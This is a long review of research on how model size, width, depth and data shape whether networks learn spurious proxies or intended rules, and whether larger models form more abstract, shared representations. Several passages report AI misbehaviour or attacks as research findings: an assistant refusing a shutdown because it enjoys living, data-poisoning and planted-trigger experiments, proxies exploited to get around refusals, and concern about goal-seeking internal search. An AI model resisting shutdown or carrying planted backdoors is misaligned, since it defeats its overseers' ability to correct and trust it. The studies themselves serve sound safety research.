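In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022), Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues offer a different explanation. The linear classifier described above places its boundary midway between the most extreme examples of the two classes. A larger sample from a normal distribution usually contains more extreme values, so the larger class pushes the boundary towards the smaller one. Discarding data restores the balance. For a uniform distribution, which has no tails, they prove that discarding data makes no difference. This explanation does not involve counting memorised points, but it is compatible with the earlier one, and both predict that relative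 group sizes matter more than the total amount of data.

### Larger models under ordinary training

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict this. Pham and colleagues trained image networks and versions of BERT of many depths and widths on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a proxy for contradiction. Larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. Among pretrained models, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network had about 18% lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one. On CelebA, size made little difference.

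Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the training objective. Pham and colleagues used ordinary training, without group weights, because developers often do not know the groups. Sagawa and colleagues had also tried this, and worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. Ordinary training gave the small models little reason to learn from the exceptions, so they had no advantage over large ones. Pham and colleagues' models also did badly on the worst group, with 39.47% accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for an earlier method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on that group.

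Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give a theoretical reason for flat curves under ordinary training. They show that a model built on random mixtures of its inputs, with far more parameters than examples, makes nearly the same predictions as a plain linear model with a penalty on large weights, even if the first model is trained without one. This implicit penalty makes the model rely partly on the proxy. The strength of the penalty depends on the number of inputs, the number of examples and the type of non-linearity, but not on the number of parameters, so further growth should change little. They also prove, for linear models with enough data, that the penalty giving the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where a stronger penalty still increases reliance on the proxy. Tuning a model for average performance can therefore increase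 its use of the proxy.

Pretraining explains why Pham and colleagues' pretrained models improved with size while those trained from scratch did not. A larger pretrained network may have learned better features for recognising birds or interpreting sentences, which would make the intended rule easier to use. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, by contrast, the pretrained part was the same for every model, so the extra mixtures added room to memorise but no new knowledge about images.

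Both papers used little regularization in their main experiments, so it is not a difference between them, but it does affect how far Sagawa and colleagues' result extends. When they applied a strong penalty, large reweighted models could no longer fit every training example, and their worst-group error fell sharply. Larger models then did better than small ones on Waterbirds, though a small model was still best on CelebA.

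LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters and found that the effect of size also depends on class balance, meaning equal numbers of examples for each label. Balancing classes does not require knowing the groups. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12% among models that fitted all the training data. Without one, larger models did no better or did worse. When the researchers repeated Pham and colleagues' experiments with balanced classes, the benefit of size on Waterbirds was much larger.

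The balancing method mattered too. On CelebA, repeating or upweighting examples from the rarer class worked at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed later in training, probably because the networks overfitted the few minority examples. Removing examples from the more common class worked better on CelebA but hurt performance on Waterbirds, where it discarded many of the already scarce landbirds on water.

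More recent results on ordinary training resemble the flat curves more than the improving ones. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared image networks with 18 to 101 layers on seven datasets. Larger networks were slightly more accurate overall but did not consistently do better on the worst-off group.

### Fine-tuned language models

Language models have far more capacity than these image networks, and they still learn proxies. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that current models associate particular sentence structures with particular subject areas, and that people can exploit this to get around a model's refusals. It is less clear whether larger models rely on proxies more. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama models were more robust to shortcuts than much smaller language models.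 But the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was less robust than the 7-billion-parameter version when writing style was the proxy in Yelp reviews. The paper suggests that more capable models may detect subtler cues. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that larger models may also be more prone to shortcuts in the prompt, but this happens without any change to the weights.

Poisoning experiments, in which researchers plant a few altered examples in the fine-tuning data, provide indirect evidence. *PoisonForge* (2026) planted 10 such examples, 1% of the training set, and tested 12 models in 864 configurations. The correlation between model size and attack success was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fine-tuning method mattered far more. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time when training adjusted all the parameters and 43.1% with LoRA, which trains only a small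 set of added parameters.

Training fewer parameters does not always make a model rely more on planted patterns. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found that enlarging the part that LoRA adds to a model made it more likely to learn a planted trigger, but also more robust to indiscriminate bad data. A planted trigger is not quite a proxy, because it adds a behaviour for special inputs instead of competing with the intended rule to explain the same labels. *Belief-Sim* (2026) tested ordinary shortcut cues. On one dataset, removing the cue changed about 11% of a Qwen model's predictions after full fine-tuning, but none when the researchers had trained only its final layer.

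## What theory says width, depth and data do to a network's preferences

In the MSGS experiments, more pretraining text made it easier to get a model to stop relying on a surface cue, but in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, more width made this harder for a reweighted network. Both results are compatible with a single calculation, which starts from the odds between two rules.

### The odds between two rules, counted in bits

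A common way to set prior odds is to give each rule the probability 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. Taking logarithms to base 2 then turns the product in Bayes' rule into a difference:

log₂ [P(proxy rule | D) / P(intended rule | D)] = G − C

G is how many fewer bits it takes to describe the proxy rule. C is how many extra bits the proxy rule needs to account for the labels in dataset D, because it gives some of them a low probability. Each bit of G doubles the odds in favor of the proxy rule, and each bit of C halves them.

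Suppose the prior favors the proxy rule over the intended rule by 10 bits, which is odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. Ambiguous examples don't change these odds, however many there are. Suppose also that for each counterexample (a disambiguating training example that fits the intended rule), the proxy rule gives the correct label a probability of 1/32 and the intended rule gives it almost 1. Each counterexample then shifts the odds toward the intended rule by 5 bits, or a factor of 32. Two counterexamples make the two rules equally likely, and a third makes the odds 32 to 1 for the intended rule.

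A larger network may have room to keep the proxy rule and memorise the exceptions. If it can store each exception in 1 bit, the proxy rule plus ten exceptions takes as many bits as the competing rule.

| Counterexamples | Odds if each costs the proxy rule 5 bits | Odds if each costs it 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 for the proxy | 1,024 to 1 for the proxy |
| 1 | 32 to 1 for the proxy | 512 to 1 for the proxy |
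| 2 | even | 256 to 1 for the proxy |
| 3 | 32 to 1 for the intended rule | 128 to 1 for the proxy |
| 10 | about a trillion to 1 for the intended rule | even |

The number of counterexamples needed for a tie is G divided by the number of bits needed to store each one as an exception. Growth can lower both quantities. More pretraining text can lower G by teaching the network concepts from which it can build the intended rule, and more parameters can reduce the bits needed per exception. If growth cut G from 10 bits to 4 and the bits per exception from 5 to 1, a tie would take four counterexamples instead of two. The network would keep using the proxy for longer, even though the intended rule had become easier to encode.

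Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a version of this calculation on real networks. They assume that a network settles on the rule p with the smallest total cost

L(p) + N × D(p),

where N is the number of training examples and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule needs, compared with the true distribution of labels. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data, so two rules tie at

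N* = [L(intended) − L(proxy)] / [D(proxy) − D(intended)].

With the numbers above and one counterexample per thousand examples, N* is 10/0.005, or 2,000. With no counterexamples, the denominator is zero, and no amount of data produces a switch.

To estimate L(p), the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra bits needed to predict labels before the network had learned the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. The task was to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy proxy to learn. Another proxy, a watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns and placed in the last column of pixels, predicted the label well but took many examples to learn.

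Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on digit shape when trained on more. In the runs with an informative watermark, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, and networks trained on still more data relied on the watermark. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. So in this experiment more data moved a network towards whichever rule best predicted the training labels, which was the intended rule unless a more complex proxy predicted them better. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining shortens the description of complex rules, which would fit the MSGS results, but they trained all their networks from random weights.

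Real training differs from the calculation in several ways. Gradient descent adjusts one network's parameters step by step, so the rule the network reaches depends on its random starting point and on when training ends, as in the grokking experiments. Marty and colleagues' networks also mixed features near the switching points, where the theory predicts a clean switch. A description length depends on the learner as well as the rule, and nobody can compute the shortest description exactly, so the 10 bits in the example stand for a quantity that researchers can only estimate.

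### Width and the difference between fixed and learned features

The effect of width depends on whether training changes the network's internal features. In the lazy regime, each weight moves so little that the neurons respond to inputs almost as they did before training, and the network learns only how to combine these fixed features. In the rich regime, the neurons start responding to new properties of the input. Greater width can lead to the lazy regime because tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the network's output.

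When the training data fits both a rule about the form of the main verb and a rule about the word "the", a lazy network can use only its random initial features, and "the" is probably much easier to detect from those. A rich network can learn features that detect either one.

The regime of a very wide network depends on its parameterization, the rule for how the starting weights, their multipliers and the learning rate change as the network gets wider. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, within a broad family, every stable and non-trivial parameterization leads to exactly one of the two regimes at infinite width. The standard parameterization leads to the lazy regime, and the paper proposes another, called μP, that leads to feature learning. On word embedding and on recognising characters from a few examples, the infinitely wide μP network did better than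 both the lazy limits and finite-width networks.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how wide a μP network has to be before extra width stops changing it. They mostly trained on data that did not repeat, as in much of language-model pretraining. On a set of 5 million small images, networks only 128 channels wide matched much wider ones throughout training. Networks needed a width of about 512 on ImageNet and about 4,000 on Wikipedia text. For comparison, GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. Sufficiently wide networks agreed on individual test examples as well as on average, and had nearly the same attention patterns.

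If this holds generally, widening a network while the data stays the same should stop changing its preferences beyond some width that depends on the task. However, Vyas and colleagues did not use disambiguating tests, and networks that agree on ordinary test examples can still differ on disambiguating ones, as the 79 transformers trained on the question task did. The width needed to match wider networks also grew with the length of training, because narrow networks gradually fell behind on the harder tasks. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not make up the difference, so narrowness changes what a network learns on average as well as adding random variation.

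When the researchers repeated a smaller dataset many times, the networks overfitted, the differences between widths grew, and wider networks did not always do better. Sagawa and colleagues' networks were in this situation, since they saw the same few exceptions over and over. Their Waterbirds classifiers were also lazy, because training changed only the weights on fixed random mixtures. But their CelebA networks could learn new features and still did worse with width, so the explanation does not require laziness.

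These results on width also don't cover the case where depth increases too. *On the Interplay between Scale and Inductive Bias in Deep Learning* (2025) shows that scaling width and depth together makes extreme activations much more common at the start of training.

### Depth and low rank

The best-understood effect of depth is a preference for low rank. The rank of a table of numbers is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. If every row is a multiple of a single row, the rank is 1.

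Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied matrix completion, in which a program sees some entries of a table and has to fill in the rest. The visible entries are ambiguous training data, since endlessly many tables fit them. The researchers wrote the table as a product of N matrices,

W = W_N W_(N−1) ⋯ W_1,

which amounts to a network with N layers and no non-linear steps, and trained all the matrices by gradient descent from small starting values. When the matrices are full size, extra layers do not let the network represent any more tables, so depth can only change which of the fitting tables it finds. On 100-by-100 tables of rank 5 and rank 10 with few visible entries, networks of depth three and four filled in the gaps much more accurately than networks of depth two. With many visible entries, all depths did well.

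The difference comes from how singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern in the table, change during training. Arora and colleagues showed that in a network of depth N, each one changes at a rate proportional to its current size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. If one pattern is ten times as strong as another and the data pushes both equally hard, the stronger one grows 10 times as fast at depth two, about 22 times as fast at depth three, about 32 times at depth four, and close to 100 times at very great depth. A deep network therefore tends to fit the data with a few strong patterns before the weak ones have grown.

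Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, give a reason that does not depend on gradient descent. Multiplying matrices can never raise the rank:

rank(AB) ≤ min(rank(A), rank(B)).

The more matrices a network multiplies together, the more opportunities there are to lose rank. Huh and colleagues conjecture that a larger share of the possible parameter settings of a deep network gives low-rank representations, so that almost any search procedure is more likely to land on one. They measured effective rank, defined as

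ρ = −Σ σ̄ᵢ log σ̄ᵢ,

where σ̄ᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. It is high when many patterns are equally strong and low when one dominates. In random networks with between 1 and 16 layers, effective rank fell as depth rose, with or without non-linear steps. It also fell with depth after training, and the result held for optimizers that do not use gradients, including a search that simply kept the best of 100,000 random networks.

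The bias can improve accuracy. Replacing each layer of a small image classifier with a product of several matrices, which adds no capacity, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories) from 57.0% to as much as 63.5%. On ImageNet, the same change raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for an 8-layer network and 0.4 for an 18-layer one, but reduced it for networks with 34 or more layers. Deep networks also had trouble fitting simple linear functions of high rank, which shallow networks fitted perfectly.

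A bias toward low rank is much harder to connect to a preference between an intended feature and a proxy. Huh and colleagues claim that the representations are simple but make no claim about the function the network computes. A proxy such as background colour may also need fewer patterns than a bird's shape, in which case the bias would favour the proxy. In non-linear networks, extra layers also add expressive power, and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes the work on low-rank bias in such networks as sparse.

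The product argument is also harder to apply to transformers, because each layer adds its output to its input. If a layer computes x + Ax, its matrix is I + A, where I is the identity matrix, and this usually has full rank even when A has rank 1. The argument then gives no reason to expect rank to fall with depth. Mueller and Linzen's suggestion that extra layers make nested phrases easier to build therefore better explains why deeper T5 models followed the hierarchical rule more often. In the odds calculation, this would mean that depth may have made the hierarchical rule simpler to implement.

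### Capacity and the cost of complicated rules

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the choice between a general rule and a memorised one. In one of its three settings, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns, and a small transformer has to predict the next ball. A memorising rule assumes that the urn is one of the D seen in training. A generalising rule assumes that it could be any urn and estimates the mixture from the balls drawn so far. The memorising rule predicts the training sequences better, but it has to store every urn. Testing the transformer on new urns shows which rule it has learned.

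Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the transformer's behaviour as a weighted average of the two rules, with weights that follow from

log odds (memorising over generalizing) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better, on average, the memorising rule predicts the training sequences. The researchers estimated K_M and K_G, the complexities of the two rules, by compressing the code and data each rule needs. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs. In the urn setting, the formula's weights had a correlation of 0.99 with a direct measure of how close the transformer was to each rule.

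Because of the exponent 1 − α, evidence grows more slowly than the data. If α were 0.5, four times as much training would only double the evidence. More urns made the memorising rule more complex and delayed the network's switch to it. Longer training favoured memorising, the opposite of what happened in Murty and colleagues' grokking experiments. This is probably because the two grammatical rules fitted Murty's training questions equally well, so more training gave neither an advantage in fit, while in the urn experiment every additional sequence favoured memorising.

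Widening the transformer's internal layers also shifted it towards memorising, and the best-fitting β fell exponentially with width. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models penalise complexity less. This agrees with the lower penalty on exceptions in the table above, but β is fitted to the same behaviour it is supposed to explain, so it summarises the trend without independently measuring its cause. The researchers regard their assumption that description length is linked to complexity for a transformer as a crucial limitation.

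Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, describe a benefit of the same extra room. They start from the usual formula for the loss of a language model with N parameters trained on D words,

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where α is about 0.46. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves A/N^α, so part of what a larger model learns stays out of a smaller one's reach. A tenfold increase in parameters cuts that term to about a third. The researchers point out that the formula may not hold at the extremes, and use it only to motivate an experiment.

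In that experiment, a network of width N learns a mixture of regression tasks, each with its own features. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility, defined as

utility = (how often the task appears) × (how much of the task the feature explains).

Suppose one task makes up 99% of the data and another makes up 1%, and the j-th feature of each has strength 1/j². The ninth feature of the common task has a utility of 0.99/81, or 0.0122, while the first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.01. A network of width nine therefore learns only features of the common task, and a network needs a width of at least ten to learn any feature of the rare one.

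Small networks also forget rare tasks between examples. The researchers repeatedly withheld a rare task for a stretch of training, for example 1,280 steps, then trained the network on a batch of it. Narrow networks learned some of the task each time and lost it again when training on the common tasks resumed. Wide networks kept what they had learned and built on it, because once a network has learned the common tasks well, they produce only weak updates and overwrite little. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they pretrained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new artificial tasks. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

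Evidence that an abstract feature matters is often rare, so a small network may drop the feature, while a larger one is more likely to keep it, along with rare proxies. Huang and colleagues' tasks are separate problems rather than competing explanations of the same labels, so their results are more about what a model can represent than what it prefers.

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, use "ambiguity" differently, to describe a context that many next words could follow. They show that when k next words are equally likely, the number of such contexts a simple output layer can store is proportional to hd/k, where h is the size of the internal representation and d the size of the vocabulary. A context with ten possible continuations uses about ten times the capacity of a context with one. h must also be at least 2k for the layer to represent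 all such distributions exactly. Early learning is slower by a factor of k, and random sampling of the next words adds error that training does not remove.

A model that runs out of capacity models contexts with few continuations better than contexts with many. This can affect its preferences when some training passages follow one rule and some another, because an accurate model must then spread its probability over both answers, and a small model does this less accurately. The effect doesn't apply to fully ambiguous training data, where both rules give every example the same label (so k is 1) and differ only on examples the model has never seen.

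### Double descent and the argument that larger models are simpler

As a network grows, its test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes where the network is just large enough to fit every training example. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* suggests that at this point effectively only one setting of the parameters fits the data, and that fitting mislabelled examples ruins that setting. Larger networks have many settings that fit, and gradient descent tends to find good ones, for reasons the paper leaves open.

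In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger explained the second fall in error by saying that, past the peak, training can select the simplest of the many networks that fit the data. Posting as evhub (2019), he then argued in *Inductive biases stick around* that inductive biases matter even in very large models, and that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. He was concerned about networks that learn to pursue a goal by internal search. He considered these to be simple, compressed solutions, so he thought a stronger bias towards simplicity would make them more likely.

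Under this argument, G decides the outcome of the odds calculation once many rules fit the data, as happens with ambiguous data at any size. The argument does not show whether the proxy or the intended rule is simpler.

A commenter on the post, samsamoa, replied that double descent appears only if training continues far longer than necessary. If developers stop when performance on held-out data stops improving, larger models get steadily better and there is no peak. Hubinger accepted this but maintained that larger models still have better inductive biases. Another objection is that training normally penalises large weights from the start and at every model size, so a bias towards simplicity acts throughout, not only as a tiebreaker past the peak. A larger network can also represent more complicated functions, so its lower test error needs explaining and does not by itself show that it learned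 a simpler function.

Two later works suggest that the link between size and simplicity is conditional. In Anthropic's *Superposition memorization and double descent*, very small networks stored individual data points when the dataset was small and general features when it was large, with double descent at the transition. Chicago Booth describes a Bayesian account by Polson and Sokolov, who find that the choice of prior determines whether double descent appears. Their example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which fits both "add 4 each time", a rule with two parameters, and a cubic equation with four. A Bayesian calculation assigns a higher probability to the first rule because the cubic spreads its probability over many more possible sequences.

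Hubinger claims that the bias of training still matters in very large networks and that larger models learn simpler rules. The first part is well supported. When Sagawa and colleagues cut the CelebA training set to make its groups equal in size, their large networks treated blond men differently, although the networks could fit the training data with or without the cut. The second part has much weaker support, and Wurgaft and colleagues' wide transformers moved toward more complex rules.

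### Which accounts predict more abstract preferences

| Account | What grows | Expected change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Marty and colleagues | Training data | Towards the abstract rule if it predicts the labels better, then away from it if a costlier proxy predicts them better still |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Variety of training tasks | Towards the general rule |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Width or length of training | Towards memorising |
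| Vyas and colleagues | Width, with data that does not repeat | Little change beyond a certain width |
| Arora and colleagues, Huh and colleagues | Depth | Towards rules that need few patterns, abstract or not |
| Huang and colleagues | Width | Rare and complex features become available, but so do rare proxies |
| Hubinger | Parameters, past the point of fitting all the data | Towards simpler rules, abstract or not |

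Predictions of more abstract preferences come mostly from theories in which the data grows or becomes more varied. The clearest prediction of less abstract preferences comes from widening a network while its data stays the same. Developers of language models usually increase parameters and data together, which lowers both G and the difficulty of storing an exception. None of these theories predicts which falls faster, so the direction of the trend in large language models has to be measured.

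## Whether larger models form more abstract and more similar representations

In the MSGS experiments, models could represent linguistic features well before they preferred them. Increasing a model's size could therefore change its preferences by giving it abstract features that smaller models lack, and there is fairly good evidence that larger models do have such features. It is less clear whether larger networks also represent the world in the same way, because some common similarity measures rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

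### Tracing an output back to training text

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if its developers added one more copy of a given text to the training data. Retraining the model for every text would cost far too much, so the method uses calculus instead. Let θ* be the parameters that minimise the average loss over the training data. If a text z gets a small extra weight ε, the best parameters shift at the rate

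dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Here ∇L(z, θ*) is the gradient of the loss on z, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the shift small in directions where the rest of the data holds the parameters firmly in place. If f(θ) is the log probability that the model gives to some completion, then

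influence of z on the completion = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

A positive value means that training on z makes the completion more likely.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied this to four language models ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. H for the largest would have 52 billion rows and as many columns, so they approximated it one layer at a time and left out the attention parameters. Their estimates describe small changes around the final parameters, so they would miss larger reorganisations such as grokking.

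In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to agree to a shutdown, and the assistant refuses because it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with it. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, and another about an Israeli governing coalition with "no right to continue existing". The top texts for the largest model shared few words with the query but described similar situations. The most influential was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal wants the crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to dying in a desert.

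Other queries gave a similar contrast:

| Query | Influential texts at 810 million parameters | Influential texts at 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A comic account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | Texts containing words from the query, such as "Nickelback" | Political satire, fake news and parodies |
| A school maths problem about clips | Texts containing "clips" | Solutions to other maths problems |
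| Code for binary search, with the variables renamed A, B, C and D | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | Binary search in another programming language, with ordinary variable names |

The researchers chose the examples themselves, and the contrast was weaker for some queries. For a simple factual query about how economists measure inflation, the smallest model's top texts often contained the necessary information too.

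Grosse and colleagues also translated two of the queries into Korean and Turkish. They took the ten English texts that most influenced the English version and measured their influence on the translations. That influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew gradually over the four model sizes.

Even the largest model's generalization depended on word order, however. A training text had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced the influence almost to zero, although the text contained the same information. The models had therefore become more abstract about themes and languages but remained sensitive to surface form.

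The researchers searched only part of the training data, and they traced completions through pretrained models, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the shutdown refusal. The results show which texts support a given completion, but not how likely a pretrained model would be to write it. They also illustrate why abstraction is not always welcome, since a developer who wants an assistant to accept a shutdown does not benefit when the model connects the request with stories about characters who want to survive.

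### Reusing a rule with new words

*Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tests for abstraction by changing the symbols between tasks. A network that learns to turn "ab" into "AB" may have memorised that pair or learned a general rule for replacing each symbol with its counterpart. If it has learned the rule, a second task with the same rule but different symbols should be easier to learn.

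The tasks involved translating sentences from one artificial language into another. Tasks A and B had the same grammar but different words. Task C had the same words as task A, but reversed the word order in the rules for the output. The researchers trained a model on A or C, fine-tuned it on B, and tested it on sentences from B with structures that the fine-tuning examples did not cover, including clauses nested up to 12 deep instead of two. These are the shares of translations that were exactly right:

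| Training before task B | T5-Base | GPT2-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 8.0% |
| Task A (same grammar as B) | 71.9% | 47.9% |
| Task C (different grammar) | 16.0% | 8.1% |

Tasks A and B had no words in common, so memorising word combinations from task A could not have helped with task B. Task C gave the models similar practice with the same words as task A, but did not help. The improvement therefore came from the grammar. An and colleagues found that general pretraining was critical to this ability to transfer grammar, and that larger models and more data improved it.

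The experiment shows that larger models are better at extracting a rule in a form they can reuse. It does not measure preference the way MSGS does, because none of its test sentences forced the models to choose between the grammar and a surface rule.

### Features shared between languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for abstract features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement network to reproduce part of the model's internal calculations using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as smallness.

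The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. They then suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, so its answers depended on features that worked across languages. They had to make the synonym features six times as strong as normal, which leaves some doubt about how closely the experiment matches the model's ordinary processing.

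To see how common such sharing is, they recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, then calculated

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in at least one version.

If 1,000 features are active in the English version, 1,000 in the French and 500 in both, the overlap is 500/1,500, or one third. Unrelated paragraphs provided a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, where Grosse and colleagues also found the most abstract patterns of influence. It was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does.

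Comparing two models cannot show whether parameters, data or some other part of training made the difference, but the comparison agrees with the influence results, which came from a different method and four model sizes. The proportion of English in the training data is probably not the whole explanation, since *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared representations form even when no language dominates the data. Still, the multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were connected more strongly to English output words than to those in other languages.

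### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If one network represents a concept the same way across languages, different networks might also represent it the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this comparison, images and texts are the shadows, and the world that produces them is the reality.

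Two networks may use different numbers of features, so researchers cannot compare their features one by one. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For each of n photographs with captions, they find the k photographs closest to it in a vision model and the k captions closest to its caption in a language model. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours in common:

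score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(vision) ∩ Nᵢ(language)| / k,

where Nᵢ is the set of k nearest neighbours of item i. If three of a photograph's ten neighbours match those of its caption, that item contributes 0.3.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another, while weaker models varied. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models, although they had not been trained on images. The highest alignment score was only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Two unrelated networks would be expected to score about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items, so 0.16 is well above chance, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real disagreement.

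"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to become more alike with scale. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Second, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists and there is enough data to find it. Third, networks may prefer simple solutions, and more strongly as they grow, which would keep large networks from settling on elaborate representations of their own. This third reason resembles Hubinger's argument that larger models learn simpler rules, for which the evidence is weak.

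The argument from many tasks is the most relevant to ambiguous data. A proxy that predicts the answer in one task will often fail in another, so each additional task can help distinguish the proxy from the intended feature. There is less reason for reassurance about narrow fine-tuning. After CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, was fine-tuned on ImageNet, its representations became less similar to those of language models. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for a single purpose may do well by using shortcuts.

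They also give a mathematical argument for a simplified world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. The best such network gives any two observations a similarity that equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which is high when a and b occur together more often than chance. If every event has exactly one image and one description, and each image or description identifies its event, then two images occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. Both networks therefore arrive at the same similarities. Real images and texts leave out different things, and nobody can photograph a belief in free speech. Longer and more detailed captions did align better with images, as the argument would predict.

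Even in this ideal case, the shared model would contain spurious correlations. PMI reflects which things occur together, so it links waterbirds with water whether or not water helps define the bird. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to match the biases in their training data more accurately and exaggerate them less, but not to remove them.

### Similarity scores for unrelated networks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, challenged the way researchers measure convergence. One common measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be tables of two networks' features, with a row for each input and a column for each feature, and each column shifted so that its mean is zero. Then

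CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the networks treat exactly the same inputs as similar, up to an overall scale. One might expect it to be near 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose that both tables contain n rows and d columns of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. XᵀY has d² entries, each the sum of n products of unrelated numbers. The square of such a sum averages n, so ‖XᵀY‖² is about d²n. XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n, which contribute dn² to the sum of squares, and the others contribute about d²n. This makes ‖XᵀX‖² about dn(n + d), and the same goes for Y. Therefore

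CKA ≈ d²n / [dn(n + d)] = d / (d + n).

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks would get these scores:

| Features per network | Linear CKA | Average share of ten nearest neighbours in common |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

When a network has many more random features than there are inputs, all the inputs are about equally dissimilar to one another. Two such networks look alike because neither groups inputs together. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected neighbour overlap between unrelated networks is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of inputs, so it does not depend on width.

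The comparisons between vision and language models used 1,024 inputs and up to 8 times as many features. At that ratio, two unrelated sets of random features would have a CKA of 0.89. Features in real networks are correlated, which has the same effect as having fewer of them, so the inflation is smaller in practice. It still grows with width, and larger models are usually wider.

Depth also distorts similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

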